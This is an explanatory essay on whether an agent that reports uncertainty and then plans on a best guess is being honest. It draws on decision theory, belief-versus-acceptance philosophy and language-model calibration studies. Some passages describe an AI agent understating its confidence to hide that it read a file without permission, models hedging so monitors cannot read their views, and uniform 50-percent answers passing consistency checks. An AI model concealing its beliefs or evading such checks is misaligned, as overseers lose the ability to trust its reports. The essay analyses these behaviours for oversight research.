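# Acting on a best guess or concealing a belief: what later reliance on a fact shows about professed uncertainty

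## The question: an agent says it is unsure, then relies on the answer

People and AI systems often say how sure they are of a fact and then rely on it. Sometimes the way they rely on it doesn't seem to fit how sure they said they were. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to move a company's data to a new server. The agent reports that it is 60 percent sure the old database runs version 14, then writes a migration plan for version 14.

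One of several possible explanations is that the agent used its best guess. It may give version 14 a probability of 60 percent and spread the rest over other versions. A migration plan has to assume some version, so the agent assumes the most likely one. In the same way, someone who thinks rain is 60 percent likely takes an umbrella without becoming any more certain that it will rain.

Or the agent may misreport its confidence unintentionally. It might say 60 percent when everything it does fits a probability of 95 percent, because training left it with a habit of hedging or because it is bad at turning its internal state into numbers.

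The agent may also have changed its mind. After the report, it could have read a configuration file, or just reasoned for longer, and become 95 percent confident before it started writing the plan.

The remaining explanation is that the agent concealed its belief. It was 95 percent sure all along and reported 60 percent because of the effect the lower number would have. Perhaps it learned the version from a file it had no permission to open, and an engineer who heard "I am certain" would ask how it knew.

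The plan reads the same in all four cases.

### The terms

An agent's *credence* is the probability it actually assigns to a claim. A person who would pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the database runs version 14 has a credence of about 60 percent that it does. *Stated confidence* is the probability the agent reports, either as a number or in words such as "probably 14".

*Calibration* is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often its claims are true. If an agent says it is 60 percent confident in each of a hundred claims and about sixty are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If ninety-five are true, it is underconfident, whatever the cause.

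*Reliance* means using a value as a premise in later reasoning, planning or action, as the migration plan uses version 14. It does not require belief, since an agent can accept a premise for one purpose and still doubt it. *Concealment* means reporting less confidence than one has because of the effect the report will have. A witness is concealing if she remembers a number plate clearly but tells the police she is unsure of it to protect the driver, but not if she says she is unsure because she underrates her memory.

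Language models often give inaccurate reports, mostly by sounding too sure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of hallucination and overconfidence, found that models hedged only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers. They hedged 11.1 percent of their right ones, so a hedge carried some information, but more than a third of hedged answers were correct and 40.2 percent of unhedged answers were wrong. The models also commonly relied on guesses without saying so. Some questions left out what they were about, much as a request for a migration plan might omit the version. Of 471 attempted answers to these questions, only 27 stated an assumption or pointed out the gap before answering.

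Models can also express less confidence than their answers warrant. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to bring on a sneeze that will not come. Its answers were correct (look towards sunlight) and consistent across samples, but it expressed its uncertainty with phrases like "I think" and "not completely confident", which greatly lowered its measured confidence. It had no apparent motive to understate its confidence.

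Training can also directly teach a model to hedge. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, a forum post, quotes documentation in which Anthropic called its model Claude Mythos Preview's professed uncertainty about its experiences "excessive, and in some cases overly performative". Anthropic traced many of these expressions to training data about the model's character. The post also reports another Claude model's suggestion that a model might profess uncertainty to make its real views harder for monitors to read. The post offers no evidence that any model does this, and the training data explain the hedging without assuming concealment.

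### What a language model's credence could be

Before claiming that a model reports less confidence than it has, we need to say what it means for a model to have confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual measurements into three groups. In the database example, a researcher could ask the model to state its confidence as a number. She could also ask it for the version a hundred times and count how often it answers 14, or give it the sentence "The database runs version 14. True or false?" and read off the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word.

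Keeling and Street find problems with using either a model's reported confidence or a count of its repeated answers to measure its credence. A model draws its words at random from a distribution it computes, so it could have reported a different number. Counting answers over many trials reduces the effect of this randomness, but the count depends on the temperature, a setting the user can change to make the draws more or less predictable. If a model answers 14 in 60 percent of trials and 15 in the other 40 percent at the standard temperature of 1, the same model given the same prompt would answer 14 about 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but they still see no clear mechanism that would make the count track a credence.

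A model's confidence in a claim about a database can't be read off its probabilities, because it assigns those to tokens, the words and word fragments it predicts, and not to claims. *Are language models rational?* (2024) also objects that a next-token probability is not a strength of belief, so credence needs its own definition. Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the measurements might be generally wrong even if the credences exist.

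In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use "belief" in a more modest sense. They treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and test whether that number predicts what the model will do. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a plain decision, and some for a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all these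 results and still deny that the models believe anything.

If the agent's bets, choices and plans about the database version all fit a single probability of 95 percent, but it reports 60 percent, then its report leaves something out. We can say this without settling whether the agent has beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a decision maker that holds badly calibrated beliefs in good faith and one that reports probabilities that do not govern its decisions.

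Smolin and Wilder's work also makes a change of mind a plausible explanation. They had two models reason about a case five separate times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had produced first, even though the facts were the same. An agent that reports 60 percent, thinks for another page and then plans as if the figure were 90 may have been honest at both points, so an observer comparing the two needs to know what happened in between.

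### Hedging that matches internal uncertainty

One proposal is that an honest agent's hedge should match its own uncertainty, whatever the truth turns out to be. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this faithful uncertainty. They distinguish *linguistic* uncertainty, the doubt a model's words express, from *intrinsic* uncertainty, which is high when the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. "I am confident" should then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one.

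Their argument for hedging starts with a set of answers in which a model has 60 percent confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated, 40 percent of the answers are wrong. A model that must never err has to withhold the whole set, including the 60 percent that are right, while a model that may hedge can give all of them, marked as guesses. The same reasoning applies to the migration agent, whose "probably 14" is more useful to the engineer than no answer.

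Calibration alone is too weak a standard here. Yona and colleagues point out that a model which attaches 60 percent to every answer, and is right 60 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Faithfulness is stricter in that the hedge on each answer has to reflect how sure the model is of that answer. It is also looser, because a model can be faithful and wrong. If the agent is sure the database runs version 14 and says so, but it actually runs version 13, the agent has made an honest mistake.

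The idea that a model's wording should match its confidence goes back to *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which compared how decisive a model's wording was with how consistent its answers were over repeated samples, and found that models of the time did poorly. Training may improve the match. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method that estimates a model's confidence in an assertion, adds the matching phrase (such as "unlikely" for a value between 0.2 and 0.3) and fine-tunes the model on the result. The method aims to leave the assertions themselves unchanged.

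Yona and colleagues extend the proposal from words to agents' actions, arguing that a model's uncertainty should govern when it looks something up and how far it trusts what it finds. If a migration agent is only 60 percent sure of something and can check it in the database, it should. An agent that doesn't check has misjudged its uncertainty, failed to act on it, or been less uncertain than it said.

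### Why the question matters for oversight

People who supervise AI systems often cannot check whether the systems' answers are right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking for contradictions instead. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, and a supervisor can see that a lower figure is a mistake before the tournament is played. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player, and found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which changes nothing about the game, moved the program's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. At least one of the two estimates had to be badly wrong. They also hoped that such tests could expose lies, assuming that it is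 easier to stay consistent when telling the truth.

The assumption is reasonable for a false assertion, because an agent that falsely claims the database runs version 12 has to keep its later answers about features, logs and release dates consistent with that claim. Claiming not to know the version hardly constrains what the agent can say later.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts against ten rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to one. They note that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence (the rule that a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning whether a further fact is true, weighted by how likely each outcome is). Checking the rest of their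 list shows that this forecaster passes seven of the ten. It fails two checks that multiply conditional probabilities and one that adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. If an overseer leaves out those three, a forecaster can pass the test by answering 50 percent to everything.

Researchers met the problem even earlier in work on models' internals. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that searches a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for a direction that tracks truth, without using labels. The method requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. Giving every statement and negation 0.5 would meet that requirement but be useless, so the method needs a second term that penalises a lack of confidence.

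More thorough checks close part of the gap. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats a model's stated probabilities as betting prices and computes the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against them. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Suppose the database must run one of versions 13 to 16. If an agent gives each version a probability of 50 percent, the bettor can guarantee a profit of 25 cents per dollar staked. If it gives each version 25 percent, the bettor can't guarantee any profit because the answers are coherent, but they contain no information about which version is running, even if the agent knows.

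Andrews and Sarkar suggest that their measure could serve as a reward in training, but they say that coherence is not accuracy. Paleka and colleagues likewise warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency scores without forecasting any better. Neither group showed that training a language model on its measure makes it hedge more. That risk follows from how the scores work, but how much hedging would increase in practice is an open question, since a real training reward would normally include other things, such as usefulness to the engineer.

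A natural countermeasure is to look at what the agent does next. An agent can claim to have no idea which version a database runs, but its migration plan will succeed only if it is written for the right version. If the agent says it is unsure about a hundred databases but plans correctly for ninety-five, it used knowledge in its plans that it left out of its reports.

An overseer who applies this to single cases, and treats "unsure, then used it anyway" as another contradiction to penalise, will penalise honest agents too. An honest agent that is 60 percent confident in version 14 writes the same plan as an agent concealing 95 percent confidence, and loses the same reward. The honest agent could avoid the penalty by claiming to be certain, or by refusing to write a plan until someone tells it the version. Either would leave the engineer worse off than an honest "probably 14".

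There is some evidence that existing methods for drawing answers out of models give confident answers where they should show uncertainty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should score the solutions as clearly true or clearly false and give the political claims scores in the middle. Every method they tested that used no labels, or labels only for easier tasks, was about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. This was true of the 2022 method, which penalises a lack of confidence, but also of methods without such a penalty, so the penalty cannot be the whole cause.

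## When planning around the most likely value is rational

An agent that assigns version 14 a 60 percent probability can have good reason to write its migration plan as if version 14 were certain. Whether it does depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong plan would be and how hard it would be to check the version first.

### Which value to plan on

Decision theorists describe such a choice by listing the possible facts, the agent's credence in each, the actions open to the agent, and a *loss function*, which measures how bad each action would be under each possible fact. An action's *expected loss* is the average of its possible losses, weighted by the credences. Statisticians call the action with the lowest expected loss the Bayes act, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the Bayes act for several common loss functions.

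The loss from a migration plan is close to all-or-nothing, because a plan works only if it is written for the right version, and missing by one version is no better than missing by three. If the loss from a failed plan is L and the agent's credence in a version is p, planning for that version has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. This is lowest for the version with the highest p, so the agent should plan for its best guess, which statisticians call the *mode*. With credences of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent over four versions, an agent that has to write a plan should write it for the version at 30 percent, even though the plan will probably fail.

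Quantities are different, because a near miss usually costs less than a wild one. Suppose the agent also has to reserve disk space on the new server. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the data will take up 1 terabyte, a 30 percent chance of 2 terabytes and a 30 percent chance of 6. Its best choice depends on how the cost grows with the size of the error:

| Space reserved | All-or-nothing loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
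|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 TB | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 2.8 TB | 1.0 | 1.92 | 4.56 |
| 6 TB | 0.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 |

Under all-or-nothing loss, the agent should reserve 1 terabyte, the *mode*. Under absolute loss, which is proportional to the error, it should reserve 2 terabytes, the *median*. Reserving slightly more would increase the error with a probability of 70 percent, and reserving slightly less would increase it with a probability of 60 percent. Under squared loss, doubling the error quadruples the loss, so the small chance of a large error matters more. The agent should then reserve 2.8 terabytes, the *mean*, even though it is certain that the data will not take up that amount.

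These loss functions penalize too much space and too little space equally. If each missing terabyte were nine times as bad as each spare one, the agent should reserve the smallest amount that it is at least 90 percent sure will be enough. Here that is 6 terabytes, a figure to which it gives only 30 percent credence. An observer who sees the reservation can't infer the agent's best guess without knowing how bad each kind of error would be.

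Using the wrong loss function can make a knowledgeable forecaster look ignorant. Gneiting simulated three people forecasting a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the prices arose always forecast the mean, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, slightly lower than the statistician's 0.97. The statistician reported the mean, but the median, which was less than half as large, minimises expected absolute error. A forecaster who used the same knowledge to report the median had an error of 0.86.

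### Plan now or check first

The agent can often look up the version before it plans. Suppose it gives 60 percent to version 14, 20 percent to version 15, 15 percent to version 13 and 5 percent to version 16, and a plan for the wrong version wastes 60 minutes. If it plans for version 14 without checking, it has a 40 percent chance of wasting 60 minutes, an expected loss of 24 minutes. Planning for version 15 would have an expected loss of 48 minutes. A check that always finds the right version is worth making if it takes less than 24 minutes, so the agent should make a 10-minute check but skip a 30-minute one and plan for version 14.

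The same comparison gives a general rule. If a check costs c and a wrong plan costs L, the agent should plan at once when (1 − p) × L is less than c, or equivalently when

p > 1 − c/L.

For the 10-minute check this decision threshold is 1 − 10/60, or about 83 percent. For the 30-minute check it is 50 percent.

The rule has the same form as one C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that a classifier choosing between two labels should answer only when the probability of one label exceeds 1 − c, where the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80 percent, so the classifier should answer whether the probability is 88 or 96 percent. Likewise, an agent that is 85 percent sure of version 14 and one that is 99 percent sure should both skip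 the 10-minute check and write the same plan.

Checks are often less informative than the one in this example. If the agent's plan would still fail 10 percent of the time after the 10-minute check, because the documentation it consults is sometimes out of date, the threshold for planning at once falls from 83 to about 73 percent. A check might also show only whether the database runs version 14, so that if it doesn't, the agent has to test for the other versions separately. The first test is then worth making only if each test takes less than 15 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for a check that identifies the version outright.

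A check is also worthless if the agent would write the same plan whatever the answer. *CONTRA* (2026) uses this idea to choose which questions a coding agent should ask its user. The method generates programs for different possible answers to a question and checks whether the programs behave differently. If the same commands work whether the old server is in Dublin or Frankfurt, the engineer's migration agent has no reason to ask where it is.

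Language models can apply a threshold of this kind when they are given the probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a game in which one of three boxes held a prize. The model could guess a box at once or look inside one first, and each look multiplied the value of the prize by a discount between 0 and 1. The paper's rule is to guess when the probability of some box exceeds the discount, and otherwise to look in the most likely box. With the probabilities in its prompt and reasoning turned on, the model followed the rule in 94 percent of 100 games. It followed the rule in 23 percent without the probabilities, and in 20 percent with the probabilities but no reasoning.

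The second half of the rule isn't always optimal with three boxes. If the boxes are equally likely to hold the prize and the discount is 0.4, guessing at once wins 0.33 of the prize on average, while looking first wins 0.27. Even so, the gap between 94 and 23 percent leaves little doubt that the explicit probabilities helped.

Agents that have to estimate the probabilities themselves often check too much or too little. In another of Ding and colleagues' tasks, a model had to write code to read a file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. When it wasn't given explicit probabilities, the model always tested the format before running any code, even when the penalty for testing was relatively high, and reinforcement learning on the task did not change this. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed budget of noisy laboratory measurements in a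 simulated search for good candidates such as protein variants. Three spent most of the budget re-testing candidates they had already measured. On one set of artificial data, another model made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings. An agent that skips a worthwhile check may therefore just be bad at deciding when to check.

### Planning on the average: certainty equivalence

The best-known theorem about acting as if certain came from research on a Pittsburgh paint factory. In the 1950s, a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, funded by the US Navy, looked for a simple way to set the factory's monthly production and workforce without knowing how much paint customers would order. As Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, the team lacked the data and computing power to work with a full probability distribution over future demand. They approximated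 the factory's costs with a quadratic function, in which costs rise with the square of the distance from the ideal level, partly because this made the problem easy to solve.

One member of the team, Herbert Simon, proved in 1956 that with such a cost function the planner could replace each uncertain future value with its mean and choose the first month's action as if that mean were certain to occur. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that the same holds for the first action of a plan covering several periods. Economists call this result *certainty equivalence*.

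Hansen and Sargent (2004) set out the theorem's strict conditions in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*. The planner's losses must be quadratic, and the dynamics must be linear, meaning that next month's situation is a weighted sum of this month's situation, the action and a random shock. Hansen and Sargent also assume that the shocks follow a normal distribution and that the planner knows the model, so only the shocks are uncertain. The planner can then first work out what to do if the future were known, then replace the unknown values with the best forecasts.

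A single decision shows why the size of the uncertainty drops out. Suppose a manager chooses a production level a, demand turns out to be W, and the cost is (a − W)². If m is the mean of W, the expected cost is

E[(a − W)²] = (a − m)² + Var(W).

The second term is the variance of demand, which measures how widely demand might spread around its mean. It doesn't contain a, so the manager can't reduce it. The best the manager can do is produce m, which makes the first term zero. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) give this derivation. The result also holds over many periods if the dynamics are linear, because an action then shifts the range of possible outcomes without widening or narrowing it.

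Uncertainty still leaves the manager worse off. In Hansen and Sargent's account, larger shocks harm the planner but don't change the best decision rule. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence* illustrates this with a controller that tries to hold a system at zero. With the lecture's numbers, the best action in every period is to push back by about 52 percent of the current deviation, whether the random shocks have a standard deviation of 0 or 3. The expected loss, however, rises with the square of the standard deviation.

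An agent that follows the theorem acts as if it were certain for only one period at a time, and it is always ready to drop the value it planned on. Theil, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, explains that the planner chooses the second year's action a year later, treating that year as the new first year and using the new information and expectations it has by then.

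Certainty equivalence is a reason to plan on the mean, which may be very different from the most likely value. If demand will be 100 drums of paint with a probability of 60 percent and 200 drums with a probability of 40 percent, a manager with quadratic costs should produce 140 drums, even though demand will never be 140. The all-or-nothing loss justifies the database agent's plan for version 14. Certainty equivalence does not support that plan, because the mean of the four possible version numbers is 14.15, which is not one of them.

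### Where planning on one value goes wrong

In the argument for planning on the best guess, every wrong plan lost the same 60 minutes. Suppose instead that running a plan for any later version on a version 13 database corrupts the data, and that restoring it takes 1,000 minutes. Planning for version 14 now has an expected loss of 165 minutes, of which 150 come from the 15 percent chance of version 13. Planning for version 13 has an expected loss of only 51 minutes, even though that version is probably wrong. Even the 30-minute check is now worth making, but if the agent has to plan at once, it should plan for version 13. It can say "probably 14" while doing so without contradicting itself.

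If every wrong plan would cause a large loss, the agent should be nearly certain before it acts without checking. With a 10-minute check and a loss of 6,000 minutes (100 hours), it should be more than 99.8 percent sure before it skips the check. An irreversible loss, such as destroying the only copy of the data, could raise that threshold further. The agent can sometimes lower the threshold by making the mistake reversible. If it takes a backup first, a wrong plan might again lose only an hour.

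An error can also take longer to fix as time passes. *CONTRA* notes that when a coding agent misunderstands what its user wants and nobody notices, later work may rest on the same assumption and make the mistake harder to correct. A wrong version number that takes an hour to fix on Monday could take ten hours by Friday, after the agent has written a dozen scripts for that version. The confidence needed to skip a 10-minute check would then rise from 83 to 98 percent, so an agent that was right to rely on a guess at first might later need to check it.

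Planning on the mean has its own weakness when a rare value is extreme. In an example adapted from the *Certainty equivalence* notes, an unknown quantity is −1 with a probability of 99 percent and 99 with a probability of 1 percent, so its mean is 0. An agent must choose between the actions −1 and +1, and its loss is the distance between its action and the true value. Both actions are equally far from the mean, so an agent that plans on the mean might choose +1. Its expected loss would then be 2.96, compared with 1 for the action −1, which it would have chosen by planning on the most likely value. The notes prove that, when loss is a distance, planning on the mean never leads to an expected loss more than three times the minimum, and this example is close to that limit.

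The agent might doubt its model of the situation as well as the facts within it. Hansen and Sargent consider a planner who suspects that the true dynamics differ somewhat from its model and wants to do reasonably well anyway. They represent this as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks harmful distortions of the model. The planner can still optimise first and forecast second, but it has to use deliberately pessimistic forecasts, and the size of the random shocks now affects its decisions. An observer who mistook these forecasts for the planner's beliefs would think it more pessimistic than it is.

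### Language models that fill in missing facts

Language models often plan on assumptions without weighing them in this way. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim et al., 2026) studied models that control household agents which can see only part of a home. A model's reasoning tended to support each possible action with a single assumption, such as that a cabinet might contain something useful, and did not compare the assumptions. The paper's method has the model arrange its assumptions in a decision tree, then scores each path by multiplying the likelihood of the assumptions by the progress the action would bring and subtracting the action's cost. Agents using this method succeeded more often and worked more efficiently than agents that relied mainly on talking to each other, though the likelihoods are a language model's estimates.

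*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compared planning with and without assumptions. It tested three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on 100 problems in a text game called Coin Collector. Each problem had nine rooms, and the model knew which room it was in and which room held a coin, but not how the rooms connected. An "aggressive" agent guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route and replanned only when the game rejected a move. A "conservative" agent used only what it had been told or had observed, so it planned a short step, looked around and planned again.

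In some runs the aggressive agents also received ten statistics about the set of problems, for instance that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 percent of them. These served as *priors*, probabilities that an agent holds before it observes anything. The conservative agents never received them. Huang and colleagues also tested a hybrid that started out aggressive and became conservative after a certain number of failures. When the models wrote their plans directly, the averages for the three models fell in these ranges:

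| Strategy | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.00–0.09 | 4.23–4.45 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 99–100% | 2.61–3.10 | 3.61–4.09 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.47–1.62 | 2.47–2.62 |
| Hybrid, with statistics | 100% | 1.01–1.09 | 2.71–2.99 |

Nearly every agent found the coin eventually, because a wrong guess only meant trying again. Without statistics, the aggressive agents failed far more often than the conservative ones and saved few calls. With statistics, they needed about 40 percent fewer calls than the conservative agents but still failed about one and a half times per problem. Only the aggressive agents had statistics in this second comparison, so it can't separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of committing to a full plan.

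Whether guessing is worthwhile also depends on how much damage a failed attempt does. By these figures, the aggressive strategy with statistics is better only if that damage is equivalent to less than about 1.1 to 1.4 model calls, depending on the model, not counting the call needed to replan, which is already in the totals. Without statistics, the damage must be less than about a third of a call, or less than a twentieth for DeepSeek-Flash. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend aggressive planning where reliable priors exist and mistakes are easy to undo, as when an agent clicks the wrong link on a familiar website. They recommend the conservative approach for automating a laboratory protocol, where a mistake may be harmful or irreversible.

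Longer routes made guessing riskier, because one wrong connection can spoil the plan. If a route depends on three connections, each independently 85 percent likely to be right, all three will be right about 61 percent of the time. Without statistics, the aggressive agents averaged 1.93 failed attempts when the coin was two moves away and 4.24 when it was five or six moves away. The conservative agents stayed below 0.1 failed attempts at every distance, but their calls rose from 3.14 to 6.62.

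The results were similar in a simulated household, where a model had to move an object between rooms and could use common sense about where things are kept. DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B solved at least 98 percent of these problems with either strategy when they wrote plans directly, and the aggressive strategy used about a third fewer calls. In a test of only ten problems, however, Gemini-3-Flash needed slightly more calls with the aggressive strategy.

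Huang and colleagues also had the models describe each problem in PDDL, a formal planning language, and let a conventional program compute the route. An aggressive model had to write its guessed connections into the description, which made its assumptions visible. The models relied heavily on connections from the statistics, especially those with high percentages, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treated the priors nearly as facts.

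Some of that behaviour is rational according to the theory. The models had to either list a connection in their PDDL descriptions or leave it out, and could not mark it as 86 percent likely. When a failed move does little harm, an agent should usually plan on the likelier option. The models also relied more on high percentages than on low ones, so they were not ignoring the numbers. An agent that wrote "room 2 is east of room 1" into its map could still have put the chance at 86 percent if asked.

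Holding on to a prior after seeing evidence against it is harder to defend. When Gemini-3-Flash was given the statistics, its failures from contradicting known connections rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem, and in some cases it put back a likely connection that it had already observed to be absent. The other two models showed no such increase. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same problems they used for testing, so the priors were accurate. They did not test the models with inaccurate ones.

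## What a single act of reliance can show

The engineer in the database example hears that the agent is 60 percent sure of version 14, then receives a plan written for version 14. She might accuse it of misleading her, reasoning as follows:

1. The agent relied on the claim that the database runs version 14.
2. Relying on a claim requires believing it.
3. Believing a claim rules out the uncertainty that the agent professed.
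4. So the agent's "60 percent" was insincere.

Each step can fail, and the conclusion needs more than the first three steps provide, because a report can be mistaken without being insincere.

### Did the agent rely on the claim?

An action shows reliance on a claim only if the claim affects what the agent should do. *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)* (Gao, 2016) gives a test from John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, on which a choice depends on a claim if the best option supposing the claim is true differs from the best option supposing it is false. Backing up the old database is a sensible first move whether or not it runs version 14, so the engineer can't infer the agent's view of the version from a backup. The choice to write commands that work only on version 14 does depend on the claim.

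Even then, the agent may not have taken the claim to be true. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, imagine that Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it will skip his station and leave him owing a $5 late fee. If Renzo takes it for granted that the scanner will accept his ticket, he compares a cost of $3 with an average cost of $4.50 and takes the express. If he instead allows for a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another, the average costs are $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he still takes the express. He acts as if the scanner will work in both cases, but he treats that as true only in the first.

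The database agent may have reasoned like the more careful Renzo. If it weighed all four versions and found that a plan for version 14 had the lowest expected loss, it never took version 14 for granted. The commands alone don't show how it reasoned. A section in the plan on undoing the migration if the version turns out to be wrong would suggest the agent kept the other versions in mind.

### Belief and acceptance

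Muñoz (2017) calls it a "familiar (alleged) requirement" that people believe whatever they take for granted in deciding what to do. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman rejected this requirement by distinguishing belief from *acceptance*. Cohen defined accepting a claim as having or adopting a policy of using it as a premise, in some contexts or in all (quoted in Soter, *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*). Bratman argued that people can reasonably accept claims they do not believe, and that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another (*Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, 1992).

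One of Bratman's cases closely resembles the agent's. A soldier in a war zone doubts that he will survive the day and says so in a letter that morning. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to carry it out, because he can't plan the day otherwise. The engineer's argument implies that the soldier's letter was insincere, even though he did doubt that he would survive.

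Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes this case and two others. In one, a man is deciding whether he can afford to do a construction project all at once. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs, so he assumes each will charge the top of the range. If someone offered him a bet on the actual total, he would reason differently. In the other, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime, and the evidence is strong. Out of loyalty, he may assume his friend is innocent when deciding whom to invite to dinner, but he shouldn't assume it if he is on the jury.

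Bratman lists five kinds of pressure that can lead people to accept what they don't believe: the need to simplify their reasoning, differences in how bad the possible errors would be, cooperation, special relationships, and the need to assume something before they can start planning. The last applies to the migration agent as much as to the soldier.

Gao describes three differences between belief and acceptance. Belief responds to evidence, whereas acceptance responds to what is useful. Belief normally stays the same across contexts, but acceptance can change with the task. People can choose what to accept but normally can't choose what to believe. Gao adapts an example of Bratman's in which a visitor plans a June day in Rome without a weather forecast. She assumes it won't rain because that simplifies her plans, and she leaves her umbrella at the hotel. If she were working out the odds for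 a bet on the weather, she would drop the assumption.

The engineer could therefore ask the agent, while it is writing the plan, what probability it gives version 14. An agent that has merely accepted version 14 for the sake of the plan should still answer 60 percent. If it now answers 95 percent, something has changed or the earlier report was inaccurate. An answer of 60 percent wouldn't show that the earlier report was honest, because an agent that concealed its confidence once could do so again.

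Cohen and Bratman differ on how acceptance relates to belief, which affects how much an observer may infer from reliance. As Soter explains, Cohen held that people accept every premise they use in practical reasoning, and that whether they also believe it is a separate question. Bratman took belief to be the default background of reasoning and acceptance to be an adjustment to it. On his view, an observer can reasonably presume that people believe what they rely on, unless a practical pressure, such as the need to write the plan for some version, explains why they would rely on it without believing it.

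Soter builds on Bratman's version by describing what happens in the mind of someone who accepts a claim. The person has to notice where her actual state of belief would influence her thinking, block that influence and redirect her reasoning. She can block the influence of uncertainty as well as that of a firm belief. This takes continuing effort, so she may slip back when tired or distracted. If she never slipped, her reasoning and actions could be identical to a believer's. A single action therefore can't show whether she believes the claim or only accepts it, although a longer record might contain a slip. Soter's evidence comes from research on how people regulate their emotions, so it may not apply to language models.

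Paglieri doubts that acceptance is a separate attitude. He argues that the man with the construction project believes costs at the top of the range are unlikely but possible, and wants to avoid financial trouble, which is enough to explain his caution. Likewise, the soldier's determination to do his duty explains why he plans his day despite his doubts. This objection doesn't help the engineer, because on Paglieri's account, too, the soldier can plan for the afternoon without believing that he will live that long.

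*Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* gives the engineer slightly more support. It argues that acceptance is distinct from belief but rests on it, and is therefore a kind of belief. In that sense, relying on a claim would require believing it. But the paper also holds that belief proper can have degrees, so she would still have to show that the agent's belief was stronger than 60 percent.

### Rules about which premises to use

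Hawthorne and Stanley argue that, where a choice depends on a claim, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it. They use this rule to explain why it seems wrong, before a lottery draw, to sell a ticket for a penny on the grounds that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will. Others have proposed weaker conditions, such as justified belief, or belief with enough support for the decision at hand.

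Gao argues that all of these rules have exceptions. A scientist may reasonably calculate with a theory she believes to be false if it is close enough to the truth for her purpose. Someone may also reasonably act on the premise that God exists without believing it, if persuaded by a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that living as if God exists is the better bet.

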